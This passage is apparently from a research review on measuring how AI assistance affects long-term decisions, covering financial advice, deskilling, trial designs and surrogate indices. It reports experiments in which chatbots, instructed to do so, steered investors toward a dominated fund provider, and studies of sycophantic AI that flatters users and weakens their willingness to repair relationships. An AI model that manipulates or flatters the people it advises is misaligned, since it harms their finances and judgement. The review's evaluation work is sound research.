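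This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The researchers asked players whether each agent had given bad advice but didn't analyse the answers, so they inferred blame only from players' moves. Both tasks drew on the same five aircraft, so a player who delayed the attack may have been keeping aircraft in reserve to fix the defence. "Best" also meant the strategy that scored highest in these games, which may not have been the best possible.

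The experiment also provides little evidence about delay itself. No group received immediate feedback for comparison, and all players could watch the score during the battle. Players may have struggled because several decisions contributed to one result, which would be a problem even if the result arrived immediately.

### Waiting for a computer

Participants in *Time is shrinking in the eye of AI* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) became more impatient when they believed their adviser was an AI. The proposed reason is that people associate AI with speed, which makes any wait seem longer.

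In the first experiment in *Artificial intelligence makes consumers more impatient* (Petrova, 2026), participants imagined booking a holiday and waited 20 seconds for advice from either a human specialist or a chatbot. While waiting, they chose between a rebate of $30 now and $35 in four weeks. Those waiting for the chatbot chose the immediate $30 more often and said that four weeks felt further away. Choosing the $30 meant giving up a return of about 17% in a month, far more than a savings account would pay.

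Three changes removed the effect:

- The researchers told participants that the AI took extra time to analyse the data carefully.
- The advice arrived immediately, so there was no wait.
- The later rebate came with a calendar date, such as 17 October, instead of an interval such as "one month".

The calendar date is the most useful of these for a designer, because it is easy to add and doesn't require a claim about how the AI works. However, the experiment used a phone rebate due within weeks, and giving a pension's date as "1 October 2056" may not make it feel any closer than "in 30 years" does.

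Participants who believed a computer had selected their car loans preferred shorter terms with higher monthly payments, apparently because the same distortion of time made the years of payments feel longer. A shorter loan could leave them better off. Although a $30,000 loan at 7% costs about $718 a month over four years and $511 a month over six, the four-year loan saves about $2,300 in interest. But a borrower who can't reliably pay the extra $207 a month may default.

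The researchers also compared car loans from the third quarter of 2022. Borrowers who used LendingTree, a website whose algorithm selects loan offers, took shorter loans than the industry average, even after an adjustment for credit scores. This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because people who compare loans online may care more about price or want to clear their debts sooner, and so would choose shorter loans with or without the algorithm. The comparison also doesn't show whether these borrowers repaid their loans or were better off later.

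### Steering people towards a worse fund

These experiments kept the choices the same and varied who appeared to be advising. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) varied the adviser's goal. Each investor first decided how much of a 100-unit income to put into an index fund in each of six periods, then chose between two providers of the same fund. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while Provider B charged 6 units per purchase and 3%.

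If an investor puts in x units each period, the final value is proportional to 0.91(x − 2) with A and 0.97(x − 6) with B. A therefore pays more when x is below about 66.7, and B pays more above that, whatever happens to the market. Because the worse provider is "dominated" in this way, the researchers could score the choice without waiting for returns or making assumptions about the investor's attitude to risk.

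Advisers had instructions or a financial incentive to promote one of the two providers, picked at random. Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better provider. The table shows the percentage who did so after receiving advice.

| Adviser | Promoted the better provider | Promoted the dominated provider |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, neutral label | 87.2 | 34.4 |
| Chatbot, labelled as the bank's | 90.0 | 35.2 |
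| Untrained person | 80.1 | 48.8 |
| Financial adviser by profession | 82.2 | 38.4 |

Investors with the bank's chatbot knew that the bank might profit from their choice, but this disclosure made no detectable difference. Both chatbots were more persuasive than the untrained advisers. The comparison with professionals is less certain because that part of the experiment was small, and the professionals promoted the dominated provider almost as effectively as the chatbots did.

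Being able to choose well without advice gave investors limited protection against bad advice. Among investors who put in at least 67 units, 87.7% chose the better provider without advice, but fewer than half did so when a chatbot promoted the worse one. These investors had higher financial literacy on average, but their success without advice may have come partly from habitually picking the lower percentage fee, which happened to be right for them.

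Customer satisfaction was a poor warning signal. Investors rated the neutral chatbot 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better provider and 3.75 when it promoted the dominated one. A company with thousands of customers might detect that difference in a controlled comparison. But a company whose chatbot always promoted the dominated provider would see only the 3.75 average and have no reason to suspect that nearly two-thirds of its customers were choosing badly. Greubel and colleagues suggest that unusually low ratings could trigger an audit, but say ratings can't replace a direct comparison of products.

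### Flattering advice that still helps

Even an adviser with nothing to sell might do harm by telling people what they want to hear. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether this pushes people further towards their first impulse in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. Their 1,510 participants each completed ten of 30 tasks covering investments, savings, public goods and other standard problems in economics. In each task, participants said which way they were leaning, either chatted with an AI for up to four minutes or didn't, and then made a final choice.

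The ordinary chatbot flattered people, in that about 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's first leaning. Yet people who started out leaning in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chat. The effect was statistically significant in 10 of the 30 tasks, and the opposite effect was significant in only one. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the chatbot to move people further apart.

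This is probably because the chatbot also gave people useful information. In tasks with a correct answer, it raised accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. The researchers also tested a version instructed to boost participants' confidence in their first leaning. That version was more flattering and narrowed the differences between participants' views less, but it didn't widen them compared with no chat.

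This doesn't contradict Greubel and colleagues, because their chatbot was instructed to promote one provider. The two experiments suggest that an adviser's objective matters more than its tone. A bank that checks its chatbot only for flattery could miss a harmful instruction, such as one to promote a particular provider.

Several of the 30 tasks involved delay. In one, participants divided $2 between receiving it now and receiving it a week later with 2% interest. In another, they invested money that would pay out after a year. These tasks have no single correct answer, because a good choice depends on the person's patience and attitude to risk. In tasks like these, participants became more confident, by 0.12 standard deviations, but the researchers could not tell whether they chose better, so the tool may have raised confidence without improving decisions.

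Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found more harm in personal disputes. Across 11 leading models, AI approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a flattering AI made people less willing to accept responsibility and repair a relationship. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that such an experiment compares a flattering AI with one designed not to flatter, so it can't show whether people would have done better with no AI. The decisions also differ. A chatbot can correct someone's arithmetic while agreeing with them, but in a quarrel the missing information is often the other person's side, which the chatbot doesn't have.

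### The time preferences of language models

People who rely on AI advice about the future may want to know how patient the AI is. Researchers often test this by asking a language model to choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. They can describe the answers with a discount parameter, k, which is higher when the model is less patient. A reward of A after D days is then worth A/(1 + kD) now.

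Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found discount rates (k) below 0.005 for language models, compared with about 0.013 for people. At the human rate, $100 in 100 days is worth about $43 now. At a rate of 0.005, it is worth $67, so the models looked much more patient.

However, the models' patience was unstable. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made a smaller model less patient and a larger one more patient. The researchers also offered models $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years that only the smaller sum could meet. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the larger sum about half the time, largely because of the order in which the options appeared. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones were right at least 95% of the time, and some of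 the smaller ones among them relied on a simple rule that failed with longer deadlines.

Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, tested whether 12 models would become more or less patient when told to. They told each model to focus on the future or on the present, then offered it sums of about 20 cents at different dates. Only two models, both designed for reasoning, shifted strongly in the instructed direction. Some of the others, including GPT-4o, shifted in the opposite direction. All 12 date from mid-2025 or earlier, so newer models may follow such instructions better.

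These tests predict advice poorly because a good adviser shouldn't apply its own patience to everyone. Offered $100 now or $105 in six months, someone whose savings earn 2% a year should probably wait. Someone with credit card debt at 25% should take the $100 and pay off that much of the debt, which would otherwise grow by about $12. A model with a stable discount rate would give one of them bad advice if it ignored their circumstances.

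*Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) studies advice more directly. The researchers altered a model's internal activity using a pattern learned from short-term and long-term answers. They then had it advise a user who could take money now or a larger sum later, across 768 combinations of amounts and delays. The aim was to show that the same alteration changes both the model's own choices and its advice. Even if it does, an unaltered model's own choices may not predict its advice. A better way to learn how a model advises is to ask it for advice for users with different debts, savings and deadlines.

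### From an hour to a decade

An hour-long experiment can show that something changes a choice. Random assignment lets Greubel and colleagues attribute the shift between providers to the chatbot's instructions, and no later outcome could overturn the finding that one provider was worse. Similarly, in the carbon task, a sketch that breaks the bathtub rule is wrong whatever happens to the climate. Most long-term choices are harder to score because, as with choosing between a pension and early mortgage repayment, no option is best in every possible future.

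The stakes in these experiments also make it hard to predict how often people would make the same mistakes in real life. In the fund experiment, choosing the dominated provider cost an investor less than 9 pence on average, while a human adviser earned £2.50 for a successful recommendation. In a real pension, an extra annual fee of half a percentage point leaves a lump sum about 13% smaller after 30 years, assuming 6% annual growth before the extra fee. People might check the advice more carefully with that much at risk, but they might also trust an adviser more after years of dealing with the same bank.

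Shortening the delay in an experiment can make the task easier or harder than the real decision. Beer game players can still remember what they ordered four simulated weeks ago, whereas a town's engineers may have left before anyone can judge their sea wall. A saver, however, has decades to compare fees, ask someone else and change funds. The fund experiment took a median of 14 minutes and allowed one choice, so it can't show how many people would later correct their mistake.

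A short experiment also can't detect harm that takes years to develop, such as an AI adviser gradually stopping people from learning about money. Greubel and colleagues note that experience could make people either more discerning about AI advice or more reliant on it. To find out which, researchers would need to follow the same people as they keep using the tool.

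## Trials of AI assistance over repeated use

People who keep using an AI tool may learn when it tends to be wrong, stop checking it, or get out of practice at doing the work themselves. Averaging the results can obscure these changes, even in a long trial. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines four effects of AI assistance to separate them.

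### Four effects of one tool

Suppose a bank follows four groups of loan officers for six months and can tell which of their decisions in month six were correct.

| Months one to five | Month six | Correct decisions in month six |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | No tool | 70% |
| No tool | Tool | 76% |
| Tool | Tool | 68% |
| Tool | No tool | 65% |

The immediate effect is what the tool does for someone using it for the first time, here 76 − 70 = +6 points. The habituation effect is the change in that benefit caused by repeated use, 68 − 76 = −8. The global effect compares officers who always had the tool with officers who never did, 68 − 70 = −2. The skilling effect, called deskilling when it is negative, compares officers who have just lost the tool with officers who never had it, 65 − 70 = −5.

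The first three effects are linked:

global effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

In the example, the tool's immediate effect is +6, but people's adaptation to it has an effect of −8, so the net effect is −2. A first-day test would measure only the +6, because nobody has had time to adapt, and the bank would adopt a tool that eventually makes its decisions worse.

The skilling effect isn't part of this sum, but it can distort another common test. Suppose the bank gives everyone the tool for five months, then switches it off for half of them. The officers who keep it get 68% right and the others get 65%, so the tool seems to add 3 points. But officers who had never used it would have got 70%. The apparent benefit is the global effect minus the skilling effect, −2 − (−5) = +3. For a given global effect, the more a tool has weakened people's unaided work, the more useful it looks in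 this test.

Knowing whether a tool helps or harms at first, and how that changes with use, helps an organisation decide what to fix. If the tool does harm at first but improves with use, staff may need to practise on old cases before they use it on real ones. If it helps at first and then helps less, staff may be trusting it too much or ignoring it. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing users to find out which, because both problems can produce the same numbers. Staff might start ignoring a tool like the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital warning system. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* reports that it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients but missed 67% of those who had sepsis.

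A tool's benefit can also shrink for reasons unrelated to its users. Suppose the effect of the bank's tool on first-time users falls from +6 points in month one to +1 in month six because the pool of applicants has changed. If the global effect in month six is −2, the changed applicants account for 5 of the 8 points lost and habituation for only 3, so retraining the officers would leave most of the problem in place.

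### Staggered starts and stops

To estimate all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which people start and stop using the tool at different times. They call it a stepped double wedge design. A simple version with 100 loan officers over five months would assign them at random to ten groups of ten:

- One group has the tool throughout.
- One group never has it.
- Four groups begin without it and gain it in month two, three, four or five.
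- Four groups begin with it and lose it in month two, three, four or five.

In month three, for example, one group is using the tool for the first time and another has just lost it. The bank can compare both groups with officers who have had the tool every month so far and officers who have never had it.

Gaining this information shrinks the sample for the global effect, because an officer who has switched no longer belongs in the comparison between always and never having the tool. All 100 officers contribute to that comparison in month one, but only 60 do in month three and 20 in month five. The margin of error in month five is more than twice what it would be if the bank had given the tool to half of the officers throughout. Wang and Baiocchi derive group sizes that minimise the worst-case error across the four effects, but these still leave only about 27 of the 100 officers in the month-five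 comparison. The half-and-half split is therefore better for a bank that wants only the global effect.

Another common design randomises each decision, so each officer sees the tool's recommendation for some applicants and not for others. This controls for differences between officers, but the results are misleading when officers adapt, because no officer in the trial works always with the tool or always without it. Suppose the bank's officers see the recommendation for half of their cases and that this produces half the habituation of full exposure. They would get 72% right with the tool and, if there is no skilling effect, 70% without it. The trial would show a benefit of 2 points when the true global effect is a loss of 2. If the officers also lose half of the 5 points from deskilling, their unaided score falls to 67.5%, and the tool appears to help by 4.5 points.

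A trial can also understate a tool's benefit. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, people agree with the tool more often the more they use it. If the tool is right 80% of the time and constant use raises agreement by 20 percentage points, a long trial that shows the tool for half of the decisions will understate its benefit by 6 percentage points. If people instead tire of the tool's mistakes and begin to ignore it, the trial will overstate its benefit.

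However, a biased estimate can still be closer to the truth than a noisy one. In simulations where agreement with the tool grew, the staggered design estimated the average global effect more accurately only in trials with more than about 175 decision-makers if adaptation was strong, or about 3,700 if it was weak. The median trial in Wang and Baiocchi's review of past research had 89 decision-makers. For most organisations, the best reason to stagger starts and stops is therefore to learn about habituation and skill.

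A review of 274 trials published between January 2023 and June 2026 found that only 51 dealt with how people adapt, although people used AI assistance repeatedly in all 274. The count of 51 is approximate because an AI tool extracted the data and a single human reviewer checked it, correcting this item 36 times.

Staggering doesn't shorten the feedback delay either, and the delay may affect how people adapt. In Wang and Baiocchi's model of alert fatigue, people lose trust only when they see that the tool was wrong, whereas in their model of over-reliance, agreement grows through use alone. If real users behave this way, trust would keep growing while results are slow, with little to correct it. These models are only illustrations, though, and weren't fitted to data.

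The design also assumes that the tool stays the same throughout the trial, which is not true of a chatbot that adapts to its user. It assumes too that colleagues don't influence each other, but loan officers who share an office easily could. A bank could address this problem by randomising whole branches, but it would need many of them.

### Whether AI help weakens unaided work

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) estimated a skilling effect over about 15 minutes. In the second of its three randomised experiments, participants first solved three easy fraction problems alone. One group then worked on 11 more with an assistant based on GPT-5 that could give them the answers, while the other group did so without AI. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. Among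 the 585 people in the analysis, those who had used AI solved 71% and the others solved 77%, a skilling effect of −6 percentage points.

This is a better estimate than the one from the first experiment, where the group with AI scored 57% and the group working alone scored 74%. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but a weak participant with AI could pass this test by copying answers. Exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people working alone and only 6 of the 191 with AI, which left an unusually strong comparison group. The second experiment fixed this by basing exclusions on problems people solved before they had access to the AI. The gap fell from 17 points to 6, so the exclusion rule probably explains much of the original gap.

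The researchers also measured persistence by counting how often people skipped a problem. In the first experiment, people who had used AI skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% for the others. In the second, the rates were 10% and 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The differences were clearer in a third experiment, which tested 168 people on reading comprehension instead of fractions. Those who had used AI skipped more often (8%, compared with 1%) and gave fewer correct answers (76%, compared with 89%).

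These results show that a short period of AI help can lower performance immediately afterwards, but not that the effect lasts, because the test began as soon as the assistant was removed. Some participants may simply have been annoyed to lose it, and because their pay didn't depend on their answers, they had less reason to keep trying than a loan officer who loses her software.

A negative skilling effect can also occur without anyone losing a skill. If unaided loan officers improve from 70% to 75% over a year while officers with the tool stay at 70% when tested without it, the skilling effect is −5 percentage points. In the fraction experiments, the people working alone got more practice. This distinction matters to employers because missed practice may pose little risk to staff who already have the skill, but may prevent trainees from ever acquiring it.

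*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested AI assistance on people learning something new. Fifty-two software developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*. The assistant also didn't save a statistically significant amount of time, partly because some participants spent so long writing questions to it.

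The drop in score was 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the unaided score, not 17% as news reports described it. Of the 52 participants, 29 had been coding for at least seven years, although InfoQ's *Anthropic Study* (2026) described the group as junior engineers. Experience in a field therefore may not protect people when they have to learn a new part of it.

How people used the AI seems to matter a lot. Developers who handed all the coding to the AI finished in about 20 minutes on average but scored 39% on the quiz. Those who had the AI generate code and then worked to understand it took 24 minutes and scored 86%, well above the average for people without AI. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%.

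Neither study randomly assigned people to a style of use, so neither establishes that people should just ask for hints. Shen and Tamkin divided about 26 AI users among six styles, so some of their averages are based on only a few people. In the fraction experiment, the 37 people who said they hadn't used the AI at all solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the group that never had access to it. The AI is unlikely to have improved the scores of people who didn't use it, so they were probably better at fractions or more determined to begin with. The same may be true of people who asked for hints.

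Stronger evidence on style of use comes from experiments that randomly assign different kinds of help. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave high school students GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. As Liu and colleagues summarise the results, students who had used it did worse when they later worked alone, but a version designed to guide them through problems reduced the harm. Fudenberg and Levine cite evidence suggesting that an AI tutor can also improve learning. AI help may also leave skill unchanged. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wiles and colleagues in which consultants could do more data science with AI, but lost the extra ability when they lost access.

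Evidence from people's normal work is harder to interpret. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at several centres and raised the concern that using AI had weakened their unaided performance. But the study was observational. If doctors find fewer growths without AI after a hospital introduces it, they may have lost skill, or they may have been busier, seen healthier patients, or used the AI for the patients most likely to have growths, leaving fewer to find in the rest. A trial that randomly staggered when doctors stopped using AI could separate deskilling from most of these explanations.

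Records of AI use can't establish how AI affects skills across the whole population. As Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, they show which tasks people do with AI but not whether people could do the same tasks alone. Fan proposes linking usage records, with people's consent, to independent tests, while randomly varying whether the AI gives answers, hints, feedback or evaluation. An employer who did this would need to schedule some work without AI.

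### Comparing judges and algorithms when outcomes are missing

Researchers could score every answer in these experiments, but bail decisions, like loan approvals, produce selective labels, meaning that the decision itself determines which outcomes are observed. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to test whether an algorithm improves such decisions without filling in the missing outcomes.

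In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides after each arrest whether to release the person without a deposit or require cash bail. In a random half of cases, the judge also sees the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score based on age and criminal history. The judge can err by releasing someone without a deposit who is then arrested again, or by requiring bail from someone who would not have been arrested again. The records show only the first kind of error.

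The method relies on random assignment to make the two sets of cases alike. Suppose there are 1,000 cases with the score and 1,000 without it, and in each set 700 people would stay out of trouble if released without a deposit, though nobody knows this number. Without the score, the judge releases 500 of them, so the other 200 face needless bail. With the score, the judge releases 530, so 170 face needless bail. If the unknown number were 750, needless bail would fall from 250 to 220. The reduction is 30 either way, so the researchers can calculate it from the successful releases alone. If releases that end in a new arrest rise from 100 to 110, the score prevents a net 20 errors per 1,000 cases.

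Judging the algorithm by itself is harder, because it never made the decisions. If it would have released 100 people for whom the judge required bail, anywhere from none to all of them might have been arrested again. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculate the best and worst cases for the algorithm. The range between these cases is narrower when the judge and the algorithm agree more often.

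In 1,891 cases, showing a judge an algorithm's bail recommendation made no statistically significant difference to either kind of error, needless bail or a release that ends in a new arrest. The judge agreed with the recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it, but still rejected it in more than a quarter of cases. Following the algorithm alone would have led to more needless bail. The judge's unaided decisions were clearly better than the algorithm's if a needless bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends in a new arrest. Below that weight, the comparison was inconclusive. The researchers also tested a language model, Llama 3, which was harsher than the judge too.

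These interim results come from one county and cover about 40% of the trial's cases, so they are weak evidence about risk scores in general. The trial also randomised each case, which creates the problem Wang and Baiocchi describe. If the judge learned something from the score and applied it to cases without one, both sets of decisions would improve and the trial would miss that benefit. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume this doesn't happen. Wang and Baiocchi note that an earlier test on the same trial found no sign of such spillover, but may have been too weak to detect it.

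A lender could use the same method by randomly choosing when loan officers see a credit model's recommendation. The lender would learn whether the recommendation reduces errors without approving applicants it would normally refuse. The method works only if the recommendation affects repayment solely through the decision to approve or refuse. It would fail if officers also used the recommendation to set the interest rate, because a higher rate can itself cause a default.

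### Asking users whether the tool helps

An organisation that can't wait for outcomes may ask its staff whether the tool helps them. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, compared software developers' impressions with the time their work actually took, which is a useful test of whether such answers are reliable.

In METR's 2025 trial, experienced developers worked on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. AI made tasks take 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, according to a later update (METR, 2026). Yet the developers believed that AI had made them faster (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*).

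METR began a new trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools, and the slowdown seemed to disappear. For ten developers who returned from the first trial, the estimated change in time per task with AI was −18% (confidence interval −38% to +9%). For 47 new developers, it was −4% (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, and Bowley warns against citing the −18% estimate as proof of an 18% gain.

METR considers the new data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them unaided. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them but makes no difference to the rest. If she withholds those four, the trial finds no benefit, although AI would cut her total time by 20%. METR therefore thinks its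 estimates probably understate the speed-up. It also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have made developers less willing to do tasks without AI.

Habituation could push the estimates in the opposite direction. METR randomised by task, so developers working without AI on one task often used it on others. If relying on AI had made them slower without it, AI would look more helpful than it would in a comparison with developers who had never relied on it. One participant compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. That could reflect time that AI really saved, a loss of patience, or both.

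Developers' refusals to work without AI are better evidence than survey answers, because refusing meant giving up paid work. But the refusals only show a preference, and developers may prefer a tool that makes work less tiring even if it doesn't make it faster. METR thinks developers probably gain more from AI in early 2026 than they did a year earlier, partly because of what participants told it. This is reasonable given how much the tools have changed, but METR considers self-reported speed-ups potentially quite unreliable and doesn't use them to estimate the size of the gain.

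Self-reports are more trustworthy on some subjects than others. A developer knows whether she enjoys using AI and which tasks she gives it. But to judge whether it saves time, she has to guess how long the same task would have taken without it, which she never observes. A loan officer who says a tool has improved her approvals is making the same kind of guess, and she doesn't yet know how the loans she approved will turn out.

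## Early measures that stand in for late outcomes

While a lender waits to learn whether its new loans will be repaid, it can predict the outcome from early payments instead of relying on its loan officers' impressions. Six months after making a loan, it knows whether the borrower has missed a payment, and its old records show how many borrowers with the same payment history later defaulted. Economists call a prediction of the final outcome from several early measures a surrogate index. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Surrogate Index* how to build one and what must be true for it to work.

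### From early measures to a late effect

The method combines two datasets. One comes from an experiment and shows who used an AI tool and how they did on the early measures, but it is too recent to contain the final outcome. The other contains older records with the same early measures and the final outcome. The older records needn't show who used the tool, which may not have existed yet. Both datasets also contain background features such as age and income.

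Researchers first use the older records to predict the final outcome Y from the early measures S and the background features X:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

They then apply this prediction to everyone in the experiment and compare the two groups:

estimated effect = average μ(S, X) with the tool − average μ(S, X) without it

If the prediction is a weighted sum of the early measures, the estimate is the sum of the tool's effects on those measures, with the same weights.

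Suppose a bank offers an AI adviser to a random half of its customers who are 15 years from retirement. After a year, customers with the adviser save 0.10 percentage points more of their income and plan to retire 0.05 years earlier. In the bank's older records, each extra percentage point of income saved is associated with 2 more months' salary at retirement, and each extra year of planned work with 3 more. The predicted effect is 2 × 0.10 − 3 × 0.05 = +0.05 months' salary, so the adviser seems to help slightly.

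This estimate is correct under three assumptions. Unconfoundedness means that, among people with the same background features, who gets the tool is unrelated to how well they would have done anyway. Random assignment guarantees this. Surrogacy means that once the bank knows a customer's early measures and background, also knowing whether she used the adviser would not improve its prediction of her wealth at retirement. Comparability means that the link between the early measures and the final outcome is the same in the older records as in the experiment. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) treats the last two as versions of one requirement, that the relationship between early and late outcomes is the same for users and non-users, and the same in the past and the present.

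Athey and colleagues prove that these assumptions can't be tested with the two datasets, because neither shows both the tool and the final outcome for the same person. The bank has to argue for the assumptions from what it knows about savers.

Surrogacy can fail if the adviser affects retirement wealth by a route that the early measures miss, or if something hidden influences both the early measures and the final outcome. If cautious people both save more and avoid bad investments, for example, estimates from the older records will overstate how much saving adds to retirement wealth. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) offers a correction for some hidden influences of this kind, but the correction still depends on the assumption that no effect bypasses the early measures.

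That assumption is especially problematic for AI tools because people keep using them. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) points out that companies intend most product changes to stay in place long after the short experiment that justified them. The bank's customers would go on taking the adviser's suggestions for another 14 years, and their savings after one year can't reflect advice they haven't received yet. The early measures would also miss any habituation or loss of skill that develops later.

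### Six quarters in place of nine years

Athey and colleagues tested their method on Greater Avenues to Independence, a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California in the late 1980s. Researchers had followed the participants for nine years, so the long-term effect was already known. In Riverside County, 4,405 people were randomly assigned to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over 36 quarters, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

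Athey and colleagues set Riverside's late results aside and tried to predict them from early employment, earnings and welfare payments. Their older records covered 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. The table compares the index with a naive estimate, which assumes the average effect so far will continue.

| Quarters of early data | Naive estimate (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
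|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The naive estimate stays far too high for years because the programme's benefit was large at first and then faded. The index is more accurate because the records from the other three places show how much an early job tends to matter later.

The index is still accurate when we exclude the six quarters used to make the prediction, which are also part of the nine-year average. Those quarters contribute 11.7 × 6/36, or about 2 points, to the true effect of 6.4. Over the other 30 quarters, the true effect averages about 5.3 points, and the index implies about 5.0.

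A more serious problem is that an analyst at the time couldn't have known that six quarters were enough. After three quarters, the index-based estimate was 4.2 points, with a standard error of only 0.4. An analyst who stopped there would have been confident in an answer about a third too low.

With the late results restored, Athey and colleagues could also test the assumptions. At six quarters, they found no clear sign that the programme affected employment in ways the early measures did not capture. But the comparability assumption failed, because people in Riverside had employment about 1.1 points lower than people elsewhere with the same early record (t = −3.0). The estimate may have stayed accurate because a gap that affects the programme and control groups equally cancels out when researchers subtract one group's result from the other's.

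This result depends heavily on the surrogacy assumption. Without it, the same six quarters of data are compatible with anything from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4.

Athey and colleagues hope that researchers will build a public library of indices that have matched long-term results, so that the next job-training programme can use one. They also suggest a quicker check, in which researchers predict results for a middle period from the earliest data and see whether the prediction holds. The bank could use first-year data to predict its customers' savings in year three. This check would catch an index that goes wrong early, but not a harm that begins in year ten.

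### When the early measures point the wrong way

Suppose the bank's adviser also moves customers into funds with higher fees. The fees make little difference in the first year and neither early measure includes them, but by retirement they cost 0.08 months' salary. The true effect is then 0.05 − 0.08 = −0.03, and the bank has adopted a tool that makes its customers poorer. This is a case of the surrogate paradox. Enrolling more customers would only make the bank more confident in its estimate of +0.05.

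The bank can do better if it can put an upper limit on the bypassing effect, which the early measures miss. Athey and colleagues show that if comparability holds and the bypassing effect is at most c in either direction, the true effect is within c of the index. A limit of 0.08 gives a range from −0.03 to +0.13, so the bank would at least know that it can't tell whether the true effect is positive or negative. The limit would have to come from another source, such as the funds' published fees.

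The best-known example of the paradox comes from medicine. After a heart attack, some patients have extra, irregular heartbeats, which doctors saw as a warning of sudden death. Drugs could suppress these beats, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) was meant to confirm that this would save lives. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, each patient first took a drug openly, and only those who responded went on to random assignment, so the drugs had already succeeded on the early measure.

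In April 1989, less than two years after enrolment began, the researchers stopped two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, caused two-thirds of the deaths. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) accepts that the drugs may suppress the extra beats at first, but advises doctors to abandon any treatment designed solely to suppress them.

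Irregular heartbeats could be a warning sign without being a good target for treatment, because a drug that removes them can also affect the heart in other ways. If the researchers had measured only heartbeats, they would have reported a success, but doctors discovered the mistake quickly because the trial counted deaths, which came within months.

Interventions often affect late outcomes in ways that early measures don't capture, according to *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026). For example, some hormone therapies lower "bad" cholesterol but increase heart disease, and extra advertising can raise a website's revenue now but drive customers away later.

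Both examples appear in *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach* (Fan, Manzanares and colleagues, 2026), which measures how far an estimate can move when surrogacy fails. Fan and colleagues used an anti-poverty trial in Pakistan in which 446 households received productive assets and 408 didn't. They predicted the value of a household's assets after three years from five measures of its welfare after two years. They then varied how strongly the programme and the final outcome remained linked among households with the same early results. They expressed this link as Kendall's tau, a number between −1 and 1 that is zero when surrogacy holds.

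When tau was zero, the estimated effect was too small to distinguish from no effect. It was clearly positive once tau passed about 0.03, and negative values of tau could reverse its sign. The most extreme estimates were a loss of $132 per household and a gain of $149. These are hard to believe because they require the programme to determine almost perfectly which of two similar households ends up richer. The sensitivity near zero is more worrying, since a link as weak as 0.03 can't be ruled out by argument alone, and the prediction reached only one year ahead.

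Some background knowledge can narrow the range. For instance, if any effects the early measures miss are harmless or helpful, the index is a lower limit on the true effect. A bank could seldom assume this about an AI adviser, because it is running the evaluation partly to find out whether the adviser does hidden harm.

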